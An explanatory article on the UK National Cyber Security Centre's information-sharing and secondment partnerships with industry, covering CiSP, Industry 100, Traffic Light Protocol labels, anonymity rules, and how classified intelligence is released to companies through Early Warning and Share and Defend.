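# Information sharing and secondment partnerships between the UK National Cyber Security Centre and industry

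## What the partnerships are and how they came about

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the United Kingdom's technical authority on cyber security. It advises the public, companies and government departments, helps to manage serious attacks, and runs services that block malicious websites. It is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, which traces its origins to the Government Code and Cypher School of 1919 (Flood, 2017). The NCSC began work in 2016, and the Queen opened its offices in Victoria, London, on 14 February 2017.

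*Organising a Government for Cyber*, an account of the creation of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) by former GCHQ director Robert Hannigan, presents it as the first national cyber centre to put government, intelligence agencies and the private sector in one organisation. Companies own no part of the NCSC but have taken part in it mainly through two arrangements. The older is CiSP (Cyber Security Information Sharing Partnership, later Connect Inform Share Protect), a members' platform on which companies and officials posted information about cyber threats. Under the newer arrangement, Industry 100 (i100), company employees work part time in NCSC teams while their employers continue to pay them.

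### What each side has that the other lacks

The NCSC has to help defend networks that mostly belong to other organisations, such as banks, power companies and telephone operators. An intruder who gets into a bank's server leaves the first traces in the bank's own logs, and officials will often learn of them only if the bank tells them. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, described the scale of the threat in a lecture at the defence think tank RUSI. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), the centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% of them had links to states. That count excludes any attack that nobody reported and GCHQ did not detect itself.

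A company sees only the activity on its own network. It may notice odd traffic from one server but be unable to tell whether a petty criminal or a foreign intelligence service is behind it, or whether its competitors had the same traffic last week. GCHQ may have been watching the group responsible for months. Francis Maude, then the Cabinet Office minister responsible for cyber security, gave an example in *Francis Maude speech at IA14*. The government's computer emergency response team had passed the telecoms company BT data about servers in the UK that attackers could use to flood a target with traffic, and BT could then assess the threat.

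Companies can also buy threat intelligence from commercial suppliers. The NCSC's *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* says the centre should concentrate on gaps in the commercial market and on cases where being part of GCHQ gives it an opportunity that nobody else has. On that view, a partnership that only shared information companies could buy anyway would be hard to justify.

Much of what the two sides exchange consists of *indicators*, which are traces of an attack that other people can search for or block. An indicator may be the internet address from which a malicious program receives commands, the domain name of a fake bank login page, or the "fingerprint" of a file, a short string computed from the file's contents that lets anyone recognise an exact copy. A company that receives an address can search its old logs for contact with it and block any future contact. The company does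 not need to know who the attacker is or how anybody found the trace, which is much of the appeal for an agency with sources to protect. The NCSC says in *Active Cyber Defence services* that it passes sets of malicious indicators to internet and communications providers, which then block their customers' access to the content. An indicator that arrives a week late may be useless, because attackers can change indicators and a domain name costs only a few pounds to replace.

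Secondments pass on knowledge that companies would never post on a platform, because nobody would think to write it down. An engineer from a power company who spends a day a week in an NCSC team might know, for example, which systems operators dare not switch off or which official advice they quietly ignore. The engineer also learns how officials weigh a threat, and takes some of that back to work. A company that shares information has to worry about where it will end up, whereas an agency that takes in a company's employee has to worry about whose interests that employee serves while inside.

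### From a pilot to a national platform

CiSP grew out of a pilot called Project Auburn, which began in 2011 or 2012. Technojobs' *Public-Private "fusion cell" created to save the UK from Cyber threats* (2013), an article on a recruitment site, reports that 80 companies took part in 2011. Security Magazine's *UK Unveils Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Network*, which relays a Bloomberg report from the time of the launch in March 2013, reports that the 80 started "last year", in 2012. Neither source is a strong authority, so the date can't be narrowed further. By the launch the number had doubled to 160 companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK government launches the Cyber-security Information Sharing Partnership*, quoting the Cabinet Office, lists their five sectors as defence, finance, pharmaceuticals, energy and telecommunications.

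Accounts of who started the scheme differ in emphasis. Stuart Murdoch (2023), in *UK's CiSP*, calls Project Auburn a joint, industry-led initiative, and contrasts the voluntary scheme that grew out of it with countries where a state authority makes companies report attacks. Murdoch founded Surevine, which built the CiSP platform, so he has a stake in the story. Professional Security, a trade publication, reported that the Prime Minister launched the pilot. Maude said CiSP had "government involvement, but it's business-led". That seems a fair description of who decided what to share, since no company had to join or post anything. It describes how the scheme was run less well, because government supported the platform, which is why members paid nothing, and the intelligence agencies supplied some of the analysts.

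The government announced CiSP on 27 March 2013, as the law firm Hunton recorded in *UK Government Launches Cybersecurity Partnership* (2013). The launch took place at Chatham House in London, and according to Murdoch the *Financial Times* described the platform on its front page that day as "a secure Facebook for Cyber Threats". Computer Weekly's *UK government sets up cyber security fusion cell* lists three parts to the initiative: a secure web portal modelled on a social network, where members chose whom to share with; programmes to build trust between sectors; and an operations room called the Fusion Cell, at an undisclosed address in London.

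Government and industry analysts sat together in the Fusion Cell. Professional Security named the Security Service (MI5), GCHQ and the National Crime Agency on the government side, and Infosecurity Magazine described the industry experts as being "on secondment". Hunton summarised their task as drawing together a single intelligence picture of cyber threats across the UK. To see why such a team is useful, suppose a drug company posts a suspicious internet address, and two days later a defence contractor posts the fingerprint of a malicious file. Neither company has any reason to connect the two. An analyst who can read both posts, and who knows from secret sources that one group uses both the address and the file, can give everybody else a warning they can act on. CiSP therefore involved lending people as well as sharing information from its first day, four years before the NCSC had a secondment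 scheme.

### Three owners in three years

CiSP began under the Office for Cyber Security and Information Assurance, a unit of the Cabinet Office. When CERT-UK, the government's national computer emergency response team, opened on 31 March 2014, it took over the platform. The NCSC took over CiSP in 2016.

The last move probably mattered most. Murdoch recalls that the founders had meant CiSP for "network defenders", the people who guard a company's systems, and for information so sensitive that the recipients might not be free to pass it on. Inside the NCSC, it sat in the communications directorate, "with very different drivers". techUK (2024), the trade association for the UK technology industry, gave a similar account in the background note to a members' roundtable, saying that the agency took a while to place the platform and it ended up in Engagement instead of Incident Management. Murdoch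 spoke at the roundtable, so the two accounts are not wholly independent. An outreach team has more reason to want a large membership than an incident team, which wants a small circle of people who can act on a warning within hours.

In 2013 CiSP had 160 member companies in five sectors. UKAuthority's *NCSC to move CiSP platform to AWS* cites the NCSC's 2019 annual review, which gave a figure of 15,571 registered members from an estimated 5,500 organisations. By 2023 Murdoch reported more than 17,000 users in over 30 sectors, including representatives of all the UK's critical national infrastructure, and called CiSP the largest public-private partnership of its kind in the world. Early members were now sharing the platform with thousands of strangers, whom techUK described as having a "very varied skill level".

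### Industry 100

Philip Hammond, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, was due to announce Industry 100, the NCSC's scheme for borrowing staff from industry, at the centre's official opening in February 2017. The government's press release, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Britain to enter 'new era of online opportunity'*, described the scheme as 100 "highly competitive" secondments for private-sector staff. It was part of a wider expansion of cyber security, for which a five-year national strategy published in November 2016 had set aside £1.9 billion. *UK cybercrime body launches private sector drive as Queen opens new HQ* (2017), a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, adds that the NCSC meant to have the 100 secondments in place by the end of the 2017/18 financial year and expected industry to fund them.

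The scheme is still running and now has more secondees than the 100 in its name. In October 2025 the NCSC put the number at 160, the highest so far, including 43 who had joined that year. Each gives between one day a week and one day a month, so together they equal about eight to 32 full-time posts. This is a modest amount of labour, so the case for the scheme has to rest on what the secondees know. The NCSC's own examples draw on that knowledge, such as research into the risks that cyber attacks pose to aviation, including its satellite navigation systems.

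### Whether CiSP still exists

While Industry 100 grew, the NCSC was trying to rebuild CiSP. After a review of the platform and interviews with its users, it decided on a new version, as UKAuthority's *NCSC plans for new version of CiSP* reported. The project then stalled. By late 2022 the NCSC was promising a launch in spring 2023, in time for the platform's tenth anniversary, with new branding and a move to Microsoft 365. The project's manager conceded in UKAuthority's *New version of CiSP to launch in spring 2023* (2022) that some organisations might have trouble accessing Microsoft's system.

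It is hard to establish what happened to CiSP next. In October 2023 Murdoch still wrote about it in the present tense, but warned that people confuse the partnership with its software, and said that government and industry should cherish the partnership whatever happened to the software. Five months later techUK was bringing its members together to discuss what to do after CiSP's "decommissioning", and gave its dates as 2013 to 2023. According to techUK, the platform's growth and its place in the NCSC had led defenders to use other channels, including Slack groups for trusted partners and MISP, a tool for exchanging indicators. Multinational companies, including banks, had also wanted a platform that their colleagues abroad could use.

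Against this, the NI Cyber Security Centre's *CISP*, an undated page for organisations in Northern Ireland, describes Connect Inform Share Protect as open, free and managed by the NCSC. The page may be out of date, or the NCSC may have closed the original partnership and kept a renamed successor running for some time, which would explain why the page uses the new name. In October 2026 the menu on the NCSC's home page listed Industry 100 and Cyber League, a newer scheme, but not CiSP under either name. This is weak evidence of closure, since a platform for vetted members has little need to advertise. Still, CiSP as founded in 2013 most likely ended around the end of 2023, and the NCSC no longer presents it as one of its main ways of working with industry.

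### What came after

In January 2024 the NCSC introduced Cyber League, which brings industry experts together with NCSC analysts for workshops and discussion groups (NCSC, *Cyber League*, 2024). It suits people who can contribute but don't have time for Industry 100. The NCSC launched Share and Defend at its CyberUK conference, in May 2024 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts*. The service supplies communications providers with lists of malicious domains to block. Some entries come from banks and commercial suppliers, and others from feeds that only the intelligence agencies can see (The Record, *New UK system will see ISPs benefit from same protections as government*). Industry 100 secondees helped develop the service, a contribution the NCSC calls pivotal.

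Cyber League and Share and Defend do not replace what CiSP offered an ordinary company. To join Cyber League, an organisation must be prominent in the cyber security and threat intelligence sector, serve UK customers, and either work across the full range of threats or hold a strategic role in a sector critical to national security. Share and Defend works through communications providers. A medium-sized manufacturer with one IT manager could have joined CiSP, read what other members had recently seen and asked them about it. Under the newer schemes, that manager may get some protection through the company's internet provider but has no obvious forum for asking other companies questions. In 2024, participants at techUK's roundtable asked whether industry should build one itself.

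## Who may join the sharing platform and who sees what

A company that posts on CiSP about an attack tells other organisations, some of them competitors, where its defences failed. Before posting, it will want to know who the other members are, what they may do with the information, and who can find out where it came from. CiSP's Terms and Conditions covered all three questions. Version 5.0 is undated, but its references place it between late 2016 and 2018, in the NCSC's first years as owner of the platform. The NCSC later changed the joining rules, and its current terms for other online services give companies much less control over the information they submit.

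### Joining

An organisation had to join before its people could. Under version 5.0 it had to be a UK legal entity that ran a network, and it needed a sponsor. In the fuller wording of Royal Gibraltar Police's *Cyber Security Information Sharing Partnership*, a page inviting local businesses to join, the applicant had to be responsible for administering "an electronic communications network in the UK". An ordinary office network must have been enough, because accountancy firms joined too, although the wording sounds like a test for telephone companies. The condition probably served mainly to keep out people with no network to defend, such as journalists and freelance researchers.

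The sponsor could be a government department, an existing member, an "industry champion" or a regional police officer with a cyber protection role. Presumably, somebody already known to the NCSC was meant to vouch for the newcomer. In practice, the requirement was easy to meet. The Government of Jersey told local businesses that any existing member could act as sponsor, and offered to provide one to any business that emailed. The form took no more than five minutes, and successful organisations received an invitation within five working days. The Gibraltar police also offered to sponsor local businesses. A sponsor found this way can confirm that a company exists but can hardly promise that it will keep shared information confidential.

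Once the organisation had joined, its staff applied individually. Version 5.0 provided for background checks on them and for the suspension of inactive accounts. An inactive account is a risk because its owner may have left the company, and anyone who steals the password can read whatever the owner could, probably without being noticed.

The NCSC seems to have enforced this last rule loosely. When it interviewed users before the redesign it announced in 2021, they doubted whether some accounts were valid and worried most about the inactive ones. FutureScot's *NCSC platform for sharing cyber threat intelligence undergoing revamp* reports that the NCSC then set out to delete 5,000 accounts whose owners had never logged in, 5,775 that had been idle since the end of 2017 or earlier, and 4,000 that had gone unused in 2018 and 2019. That makes 14,775 accounts, against just over 11,000 active members,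 so by these figures a company that posted to the whole membership in early 2021 was sharing with more dormant accounts than active ones. The NCSC emailed the owners a last chance to log in and also planned to remove anything posted from the deleted accounts, as UKAuthority reported.

### The newer joining rules

The rules had changed by the time the platform took the name Connect Inform Share Protect. The NI Cyber Security Centre's page for applicants does not mention a sponsor. The NCSC had to approve each member, and it could send the application to a Regional Organised Crime Unit, a police unit covering several forces, for verification. Eligibility also now depended on the applicant's job instead of the organisation's network. Members had to work in a UK organisation and have some responsibility for IT or cyber security. People outside the UK could apply only if their organisation had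 a UK presence and they were responsible for the security of its UK operations. A multinational bank's security team in Singapore might therefore be unable to read posts by its London colleagues, even if both teams were working on the same intrusion.

The NCSC accepted regulators' staff only if they looked after the regulator's own cyber security and had no part in regulating anybody. Few companies would describe a breach in front of an official who might later fine them for it. The NCSC did not accept academics or students. The page gives no reason, but the platform is for people who defend networks, and academics have a professional interest in publishing what they learn. University security staff could presumably still join, since they would meet the test for the applicant's job, and Murdoch counted the country's most prestigious research universities among CiSP's users in 2023.

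These rules look better suited than the old ones to a platform with thousands of members. Sponsorship works when sponsors know the people they vouch for and lose something if they are wrong. Once any of several thousand organisations could sponsor any other, the NCSC could not rely on either condition, so the obvious alternative was to check applicants itself.

### What the labels permitted

CiSP used the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that show how far recipients may pass information on. The member that first discloses the information, called the originator, chooses the colour. According to SecurityWeek, the UK's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre established the protocol in 1999, and FIRST, the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, published its first version of the protocol in August 2016.

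The NCSC still uses the four original colours in the contract for its online services. NCSC's *Terms and Conditions*, last amended on 13 November 2025, define them in this way:

| Label | Who may receive the information | When a source would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only those who took part in the exchange, meeting or conversation where the source disclosed it | Other people could not act on it effectively, and misuse could damage somebody's privacy, reputation or operations |
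| Amber | Members of the recipient's own organisation, and clients or customers who need it to protect themselves | Recipients need help to act on it, but wider sharing carries risks |
| Green | Peers and partner organisations in the same sector or community, but not through public channels | It is useful for the awareness of the wider community |
| White | Anyone, subject to copyright | It carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

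Amber allows wider sharing than it appears to, because members may pass a warning to clients that need it. A security company that looks after 300 other firms, for example, may send it to every one of them that needs it. A source that doesn't want this can add its own limit, which recipients must respect.

The NCSC's terms recommend exchanging Red information by word of mouth in most circumstances, but Murdoch and techUK both recall that CiSP's founders wanted the platform to carry it. Definitions of Red also differed. Surevine, the company that built the platform, described Red in 2015 as information "solely between the industrial partner" and the government. If one of six banks in a discussion posted something at Red, the other five could see it under the wording in the table but not under Surevine's. A company would need to know which definition its readers were using before it disclosed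 anything at Red.

The protocol itself provides no penalty for a member that ignores a label. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, points out in a fact sheet that TLP, unlike a formal classification system, is not legally binding. Any legal force has to come from an agreement between the parties, such as the NCSC's current terms. A person who accepts those terms commits their organisation to a binding contract, which includes a duty to follow the labels. For central government bodies the same text is only a non-binding memorandum of understanding, so a ministry that leaks Amber material does not break a contract as a company would. The NCSC can also close any account at any time and for any reason, which is probably the more practical threat. Both sanctions depend on finding out who leaked, which may be impossible when thousands of people have been able to read a post.

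### The 2022 revision

FIRST released TLP 2.0 in August 2022, after a group of more than 50 practitioners had worked on it since 2019. The new version renamed White to Clear, which CISA described as more inclusive and as having a better connotation, since most English speakers know what it means to clear something for publication. Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* lists other changes, including plainer English for non-native speakers and definitions of "community", "organization" and "client". These definitions matter because recipients who may share Green information "within the community" need to know where the community ends.

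The change that affected companies most was a stricter form of Amber, written TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which limits the information to the recipient's own organisation. The security company with 300 clients may use a warning with this label to protect itself but may not send it to any of them. CISA says many people in the industry were already adding this restriction by hand. The revision gave them a standard way to write it. FIRST (2022) treats strict Amber as a variant of Amber, so it still counts four labels, and it regards only the labels in its standard as valid.

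FIRST wanted everyone to adopt the new version by January 2023. CISA switched on 1 November 2022 but planned to leave its automated system for exchanging indicators on the old version until October 2024 (CISA, 2022). More than three years after the revision, the NCSC's online terms still define White and have no entry for strict Amber. The old name is harmless because White and Clear mean the same, but the missing label could cause trouble. A company that receives a strict Amber warning and looks up Amber in its contract with the NCSC will read that it may tell its clients.

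### Why the builder kept labels simple and took names out

Surevine's *Countering the Cyber Threat through Trusted and Secure Cross-Domain Collaboration* (2015), a two-page position paper from when CERT-UK ran CiSP, sets out the thinking behind the platform's design. Surevine had already built information-sharing systems for government agencies, and it borrowed from their methods. In those systems, each document has a sensitivity level and a set of categories, each user has a clearance, and the software compares the two before opening the document. Such schemes can express very fine distinctions, but they are complicated, and their users have usually had some training.

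Surevine reported that a simple traffic-light policy had been "extremely effective" at letting CiSP's untrained users convey how sensitive their information was. The paper gives no figures for this, and Surevine was describing its own product. Surevine also conceded that a more complex scheme might work. Still, the argument for simplicity is good. An engineer dealing with an intrusion will not study a manual on markings, and if the label is hard to choose, they will probably choose the wrong one or not post at all.

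Although the labels were simple for users, Surevine proposed that the software weigh each label together with what the threat data contained, where it had come from and which organisation wanted to see it. The decision could then change as more became known, for example if an incident that first looked isolated turned out to be part of a campaign against several companies. Surevine expected a typical policy to allow more sharing among organisations hit by the same attack, because they have the most use for the details and less reason to be embarrassed in front of one another.

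Surevine also removed names to spare organisations embarrassment. It had found most of them unwilling to share anything that revealed an earlier weakness in their defences, even inside a closed system. Its remedy was to "sanitize" the data at the point of sharing, removing whatever identified the source before anybody else received a copy, because a name can't be recalled once thousands of people have read it. The label partly controlled how much the software removed. Surevine believed anonymity would lead companies to share more, but the paper gives no evidence that it did.

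Removing names made messages harder to verify. An author can show that a message is genuine by adding a digital signature, which anybody can check even after others have passed the message on. But a signature identifies the signer, which defeats the purpose of an anonymous post, and it no longer matches once the text has been changed by sanitising. Surevine therefore preferred to verify the system that delivered a message rather than its author. A reader of an anonymous post could be sure that it came from the platform, but had to trust the platform's operators that it came from a real member. The members' complaint in 2021 about doubtful accounts is therefore more serious than it first appears, because readers of anonymous posts have little to rely on except the quality of the admission checks.

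### Who could look behind an anonymous post

Under version 5.0 of the terms, NCSC administrators could read every post on the platform, which held more than 29,000 pieces of content by 2021. Analysts in the Fusion Cell, including company secondees, whom the terms called "Embeds", could see who had written an anonymous post. A company that posted anonymously on CiSP was therefore hidden from other members, but a rival's employee seconded to the Fusion Cell could still identify it.

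Analysts have sensible reasons to see who wrote an anonymous post. To judge the size of a campaign, they need to know whether two posts about the same malicious program come from two victims or from one company posting twice. They may also need to ask the author for a copy of the file. If a post looks implausible, it helps to know whether it comes from a large bank's security team or from a newcomer. These reasons do not strictly require the analyst to be a government employee or a secondee. But industry staff had been part of the Fusion Cell from the start, and a secondee who could not see what the other analysts saw would have been of limited use. The risk of secondees favouring their employers needed separate safeguards.

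### Private and Secret Groups

Members who did not want to address the whole platform could use a smaller group. Some groups were for a region, such as the Northern Ireland community and the Channel Islands "node", and others were for a profession. The accountancy body ICAEW (2018) launched a "safe space" on CiSP where its members could disclose attacks on their firms without damaging their reputation. In *Membership of the CiSP will help accountancy firms defend themselves*, ACCA, another accountancy body, invited members to sign up to a new private group for their sector.

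Version 5.0 distinguished Private Groups from Secret Groups. In social-network software, which CiSP took as its model, outsiders can usually see that a private group exists but cannot read its contents, while they cannot see a secret group at all. CiSP's groups probably worked similarly. ACCA could advertise its private group and tell accountants to select it, which suggests that private groups were not meant to be hidden.

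The distinction also affected the Fusion Cell, whose industry and police secondees had no access to a Secret Group unless the group invited them. The NCSC's administrators could still read posts there, as they could everywhere else. The rule probably singled out company secondees because they go back to employers that may compete with the group's members, and cannot forget what they have read. Police secondees belong to forces that investigate crimes, and a victim may want to understand an intrusion before deciding whether to involve the police. The group could invite either kind of secondee when that would help, for example if someone from a telecoms company might be able to explain some odd traffic.

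The drawback of Secret Groups was that they hid information from some of the people whose job was to connect it. If banks and power companies discussed the same attacker in separate Secret Groups, a secondee in the Fusion Cell could see neither conversation, and the NCSC would have to rely on its own staff to notice the overlap.

### A bank reports an intrusion

Suppose a bank finds that an intruder got into one of its file servers through a remote-access system the bank had failed to update. The bank has two indicators, the internet address that the intruder's program contacted and the program's fingerprint. It posts both to all CiSP members, with a short account of how the intruder got in. It labels the post Amber and chooses to remain anonymous.

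Every member can now read the post. An engineer at a power company may share it with colleagues so they can search their logs for the address, and a member at a security company may warn any clients that need to know. Neither may put it on a public website, and the engineer may not forward it to a friend at an unconnected firm. Many more people than the members themselves are still allowed to see the information. The bank could exclude clients by saying so in the post or, since 2022, by using strict Amber.

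Ordinary members do not see the bank's name. Analysts in the Fusion Cell can find it out, and one of them may be on loan from another bank. Other readers may be able to guess it. The address and the fingerprint point to the attacker and reveal nothing about the victim. But if the intruder had also set up a fake login page, its domain name would probably imitate the bank's, revealing the target to anyone who read it. Sanitising software cannot solve this problem, so the bank would have to choose between withholding a useful indicator and giving up its anonymity.

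If the bank labels the post Red, who can see it depends on which definition of Red applies. Under Surevine's description, only the government side receives it. Under the NCSC's current wording, the people in that exchange can read it but may not tell anyone else, including their own colleagues. The engineer at the power company, if included, would know about the malicious address but could not ask the team that keeps the logs to look for it. Red is therefore poorly suited to defending against an incident, though it suits discussing one. A careful bank would post the full story at Red and, separately, just the address and fingerprint at Amber or Green. Anonymity also protects the bank less at Red, because in a discussion among six people the other five can often work out who is speaking.

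Now suppose the bank belongs to a Secret Group with five other banks and posts there under its own name. The five learn the name, and the NCSC's administrators can too. Neither the secondee from a rival bank nor a police secondee learns it unless the group has invited that person. If the post is labelled Amber, each of the five may share the warning with colleagues and with clients who need it. If it is labelled Red, only the people in the discussion may have it. The power company, which may have the same intruder in its network, hears nothing until the bank agrees to a wider release.

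The bank's warning reaches the most people if it posts anonymously at Amber, but company secondees can then find out its name. Posting to the Secret Group instead keeps the name from the secondees but reveals it to five competitors, whom the bank at least knows and has chosen to trust.

### What the same bank would find today

The NCSC's current online terms cover services such as Early Warning, Mail Check and Web Check, but not CiSP. Organisations no longer need a sponsor to vouch for them, because users of these services deal with the NCSC and not with one another. The first person to register for an organisation on the MyNCSC portal becomes its administrator once the NCSC is satisfied that they probably have the authority to act for it. The administrator then decides which colleagues get access.

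The bank would also lose its choice of label, because under these terms all information an organisation makes available to the NCSC in connection with the services counts as Green. The NCSC may use it for its statutory functions, and may share it for those purposes with other parts of government, other public bodies and "relevant third-parties". It may publish the information only in aggregated and anonymised form. The clause also covers information the NCSC collected before the organisation accepted the terms.

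Green is a reasonable default for much of what these services handle, such as the settings of a company's email system, and labelling each item would be a nuisance. But it would be a poor default for an account of how an intruder got into a bank. CiSP let the originator decide, case by case, how widely such an account could be shared, and the NCSC's standard terms contain no equivalent.

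## Turning secret intelligence into something a company can use

The TLP labels cover what companies tell one another and the NCSC, but information that starts inside GCHQ comes under a stricter system. The Cabinet Office (2024) sorts government information into OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and its policy covers everything that officials create, send or receive in their work. Most of this is OFFICIAL, and officials can share it with a company that has a good reason to see it. The two higher levels are for information that could do serious harm if adversaries obtained it. Only vetted people may read it regularly, usually in approved buildings and always on approved computers, which do not include a company's firewall.

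### Why a harmless-looking address can be secret

GCHQ might break into a server that a foreign intelligence service uses to run attacks, and find a list of British water companies along with the internet address the attackers plan to use to control the companies' machines. The secret would be that GCHQ knew the address before the attack. The address itself is not sensitive, and any victim could later find it in its own logs. If every company on the list blocked the address the night before the attack, the attackers would probably conclude that somebody was reading their files and move to a server that GCHQ couldn't see. This would protect the companies from one attack, but GCHQ might then be unable to warn them of later ones.

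If GCHQ keeps the address secret, even company engineers with clearance have no lawful way to block it. To block it, they would have to load it into ordinary security software, which uncleared colleagues and outside contractors can read and which may come from a foreign supplier.

Intelligence agencies and victims can also disagree about what to do once an intruder is inside. The agency may want to watch for a while and learn more, whereas the victim usually wants the intruder out. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Cyber Security of the UK's Critical National Infrastructure* (2018), a report by MPs and peers, Rob Shaw of NHS Digital described a more general form of this disagreement. Looking back on the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, Shaw expected that the NCSC would sometimes take a security view while the health service took a healthcare view. Shaw would always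 put patient safety before intelligence.

The NCSC has four main ways around the classification problem, and they differ in what they give up:

| Route | Speed | Detail the company gets | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the source and share the rest under TLP | Slow if officials must agree what to cut, fast if the facts were never secret | Indicators and advice, but seldom the reasons | Anyone the label allows |
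| Brief vetted staff | Fast for people who already have clearance, otherwise weeks or months | The most, including who is attacking and why | A few people in each company |
| Early Warning | Automatic | Which of its machines has a problem, and what kind | Organisations that have registered |
| Share and Defend | Close to real time | None | Customers of the internet providers that take part |

### Removing the source

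Under CiSP's terms, material that began as classified had to be stripped of anything that could reveal its source, then given a TLP label in place of its government marking.

In the water example, the companies might receive the address, labelled Amber, with advice to search their logs for it. They would not learn who was behind it or that their names were on a list. Even this much could reveal GCHQ's involvement if it were released too early. Officials can reduce the risk by releasing the address among hundreds of others, or by waiting until a victim or a commercial supplier reports it, though waiting leaves the companies without the warning in the meantime.

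A better solution, where possible, is to start from unclassified material. In The Cipher Brief's *Allying Public and Private Forces on the Front Lines of Cybersecurity*, Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, said that under the NCSC's model, government and industry staff work first with unclassified information and take a discovery back into classified channels only by exception. If analysts begin with a company's own logs, they can usually share what they find with its engineers straight away. Secret knowledge can still help the analysts decide where to look.

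The NCSC can also issue different versions of the same warning. In April 2018 it published an alert with the US government about Russian intrusions into internet infrastructure. Paul Smith of the trade body Water UK told the Joint Committee that the water sector had also received non-public information with more technical detail about what to look for. Jonathan Brearley of the energy regulator Ofgem confirmed that energy companies, too, get NCSC advice that is not public. James Gray, an MP on the committee, struggled to see what the public alert had added, since the regulators had known about the weaknesses for some time. Steve Unger of the communications regulator Ofcom assumed that the agencies had gone public because the threat now looked greater; news of a greater threat is useful to a company's board but gives its engineers nothing new to search for.

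Some attacks are also hard to reduce to a list of indicators. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber resilience of the UK’s Critical National Infrastructure (CNI)*, evidence to another parliamentary committee in 2023, describes two warnings that the NCSC issued jointly that year. One gave details of Snake, a Russian espionage program with targets in more than 50 countries, and defenders can look for traces of such a program. The other concerned Chinese state-sponsored intruders who broke into networks and then used the administration tools already installed there. A company can't block its own tools, so it needs a description of how the intruders behave. That description is likely to be harder to release than an address without showing how closely somebody has watched them.

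The reasons behind a warning are harder still to share. A judgement that a foreign intelligence service has lost interest in British water companies may rest on one intercepted conversation, and the service might guess this if it read the judgement. Removing the source therefore tends to leave a company knowing what to block but not how worried to be.

### Briefing people with clearance

The government can explain its reasons to people it has vetted. Security Check (SC) is for people who regularly need SECRET material, and also allows occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material. For SC, vetting officers check the applicant's criminal record, finances and any record held by MI5. Developed Vetting (DV) allows regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material. It adds a long interview about the applicant's private life, a closer look at their finances, and enquiries with people who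 know them.

SC clearance usually takes weeks and DV takes months, so a company has to choose whom to put forward before an attack happens. Employees can't apply on their own, because a sponsor has to show that their work requires clearance. Applicants normally need to have lived in the UK for the past five years for SC and ten for DV, although officials have some discretion. Security teams recruit internationally, so the residency rules exclude many people with the right skills. The vetting rules probably also favour former soldiers and officials, who are more likely to have held a clearance before.

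The number of cleared people varies greatly between sectors. In March 2018, three infrastructure operators described how they vetted staff at a private hearing for the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Cyber Security* (2018) inquiry. Phil Sheppard of National Grid said that everyone who worked on the control systems in its control centres, or supported its critical systems, had security clearance. Network Rail gave all staff a basic check and vetted those working in secure systems more thoroughly. Shaw mentioned references and criminal-record checks for NHS staff. On this evidence, officials could brief the people who run the electricity grid much more easily than those who run a hospital's computers.

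Clearance creates a problem when the person who has it must persuade somebody who doesn't. A security chief might learn at a SECRET briefing that a foreign service has compromised one of the company's suppliers. The remedy is to drop the supplier, which will cost several million pounds, but the security chief can tell the finance director only that there is a good reason. A board may accept this once or twice from somebody it trusts, but an engineer who has to replace the equipment also needs to know what to look for. A briefing therefore works best if officials also supply wording that the security chief may repeat.

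At the March hearing, the MP Dominic Grieve asked whether the more serious attacks on National Grid had aimed to steal information or to destroy its systems. Sheppard had no detail that could be shared with the committee, even in private or in writing, and suggested asking the NCSC. Parliament later published the transcript with asterisks in place of several other answers. RUSI's *Why British spooks are reaching out to the private sector* (2025) repeats a comment from *The Economist* that the national-security community finds it very hard to change its "lack of transparency, the caution around security clearances".

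### Telling a company about its own network

Early Warning avoids the need for clearance by telling a company only about itself. The company registers its domain names and internet addresses with the NCSC for free. The NCSC collects data about malicious activity from public, commercial and closed sources, some of which companies can't get elsewhere. Software compares this data with the registered names and addresses. If a machine at one of the company's addresses has contacted a server that controls a known virus, for instance, the company receives an alert. The service also reports weaknesses, such as a remote-access system that the company has left open to the whole internet.

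An alert needs to contain little more than the time, the address of the company's own machine and the type of problem, so it reveals little about the NCSC's sources. Engineers also have much less to read than in a general bulletin, and a warning about one infected machine is much easier to deal with. Network Rail's chief security officer, Peter Gibbons, told the Joint Committee that the NCSC put out "an awful lot of information" and that the company did not have enough people to read it all.

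Early Warning's drawback is that, except when it reports a weakness, it can alert a company only after something has gone wrong. In the water example, it could not pass on the attackers' list of targets, but it might detect the first infected machine. For a rare and sensitive intrusion, even an automatic alert could reveal too much, so officials would probably want to approach the company in person. Ciaran Martin, then head of the NCSC, told the Joint Committee in June 2018 that such conversations were difficult for the company and that it could take time to reach a shared understanding of what had happened.

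An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. Before WannaCry, the NHS's central bodies had assumed that hospitals acted on the alerts they received. Shaw told the March hearing that NHS Digital had sent two broadcasts, yet 80 of about 240 hospital organisations were infected or disconnected themselves as a precaution. Afterwards the health service required hospitals to acknowledge a high-severity alert within a set time and say what they planned to do. The NCSC has no enforcement powers, so it can't demand this of private companies that have signed up to Early Warning.

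### Blocking sites without telling anybody why

At the April 2018 hearing, Smith asked the government for "protective controls as a service". Smith wondered whether somebody could stop attacks that came in through national networks before a water company had to deal with them. Share and Defend, introduced six years later, does something close to this, though mainly for the general public.

The service works through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to turn a website's name into a numerical internet address. Most customers' devices send their DNS requests to their internet provider. The NCSC gives the provider a list of malicious names, and when a customer clicks on a link to one of them, the provider's system withholds the real address. Computer Weekly reports that, besides the commercial and secret feeds, the list draws on reports from the public, on companies that run protective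 DNS services, and on the NCSC's work to have malicious sites taken down.

This mixture should help keep sources secret, because an attacker who finds that a domain no longer works can't easily tell whether a member of the public reported it, a bank spotted it or GCHQ read about it on the attacker's own server. The customer needs no clearance and learns nothing secret. The provider sees the domain name but doesn't need to know why it is on the list. The NCSC can therefore use some information that it could not explain to anybody outside government, provided the block itself doesn't reveal the source.

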